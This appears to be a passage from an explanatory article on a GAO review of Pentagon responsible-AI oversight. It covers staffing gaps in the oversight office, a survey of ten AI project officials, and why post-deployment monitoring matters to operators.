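The office responsible for the programme had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council where the services share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

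GAO also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some of their answers:

| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles | 4 |
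| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The review covered ten of 378 projects, so it can't show how common these problems are. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told reporters that the principles come from a memo and are not a binding instruction.

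The three officials who did not know about monitoring are the most worrying for an operator. Without monitoring, a drop in a system's accuracy since its tests may go unnoticed, and she would go on trusting it as much as before. Monitoring would also supply the checked cases that both of her rates depend on.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. Officials in the responsible-AI office's parent organisation told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while it was being restructured. GAO had earlier recommended that the Pentagon set a timetable for working out who belongs to its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025.
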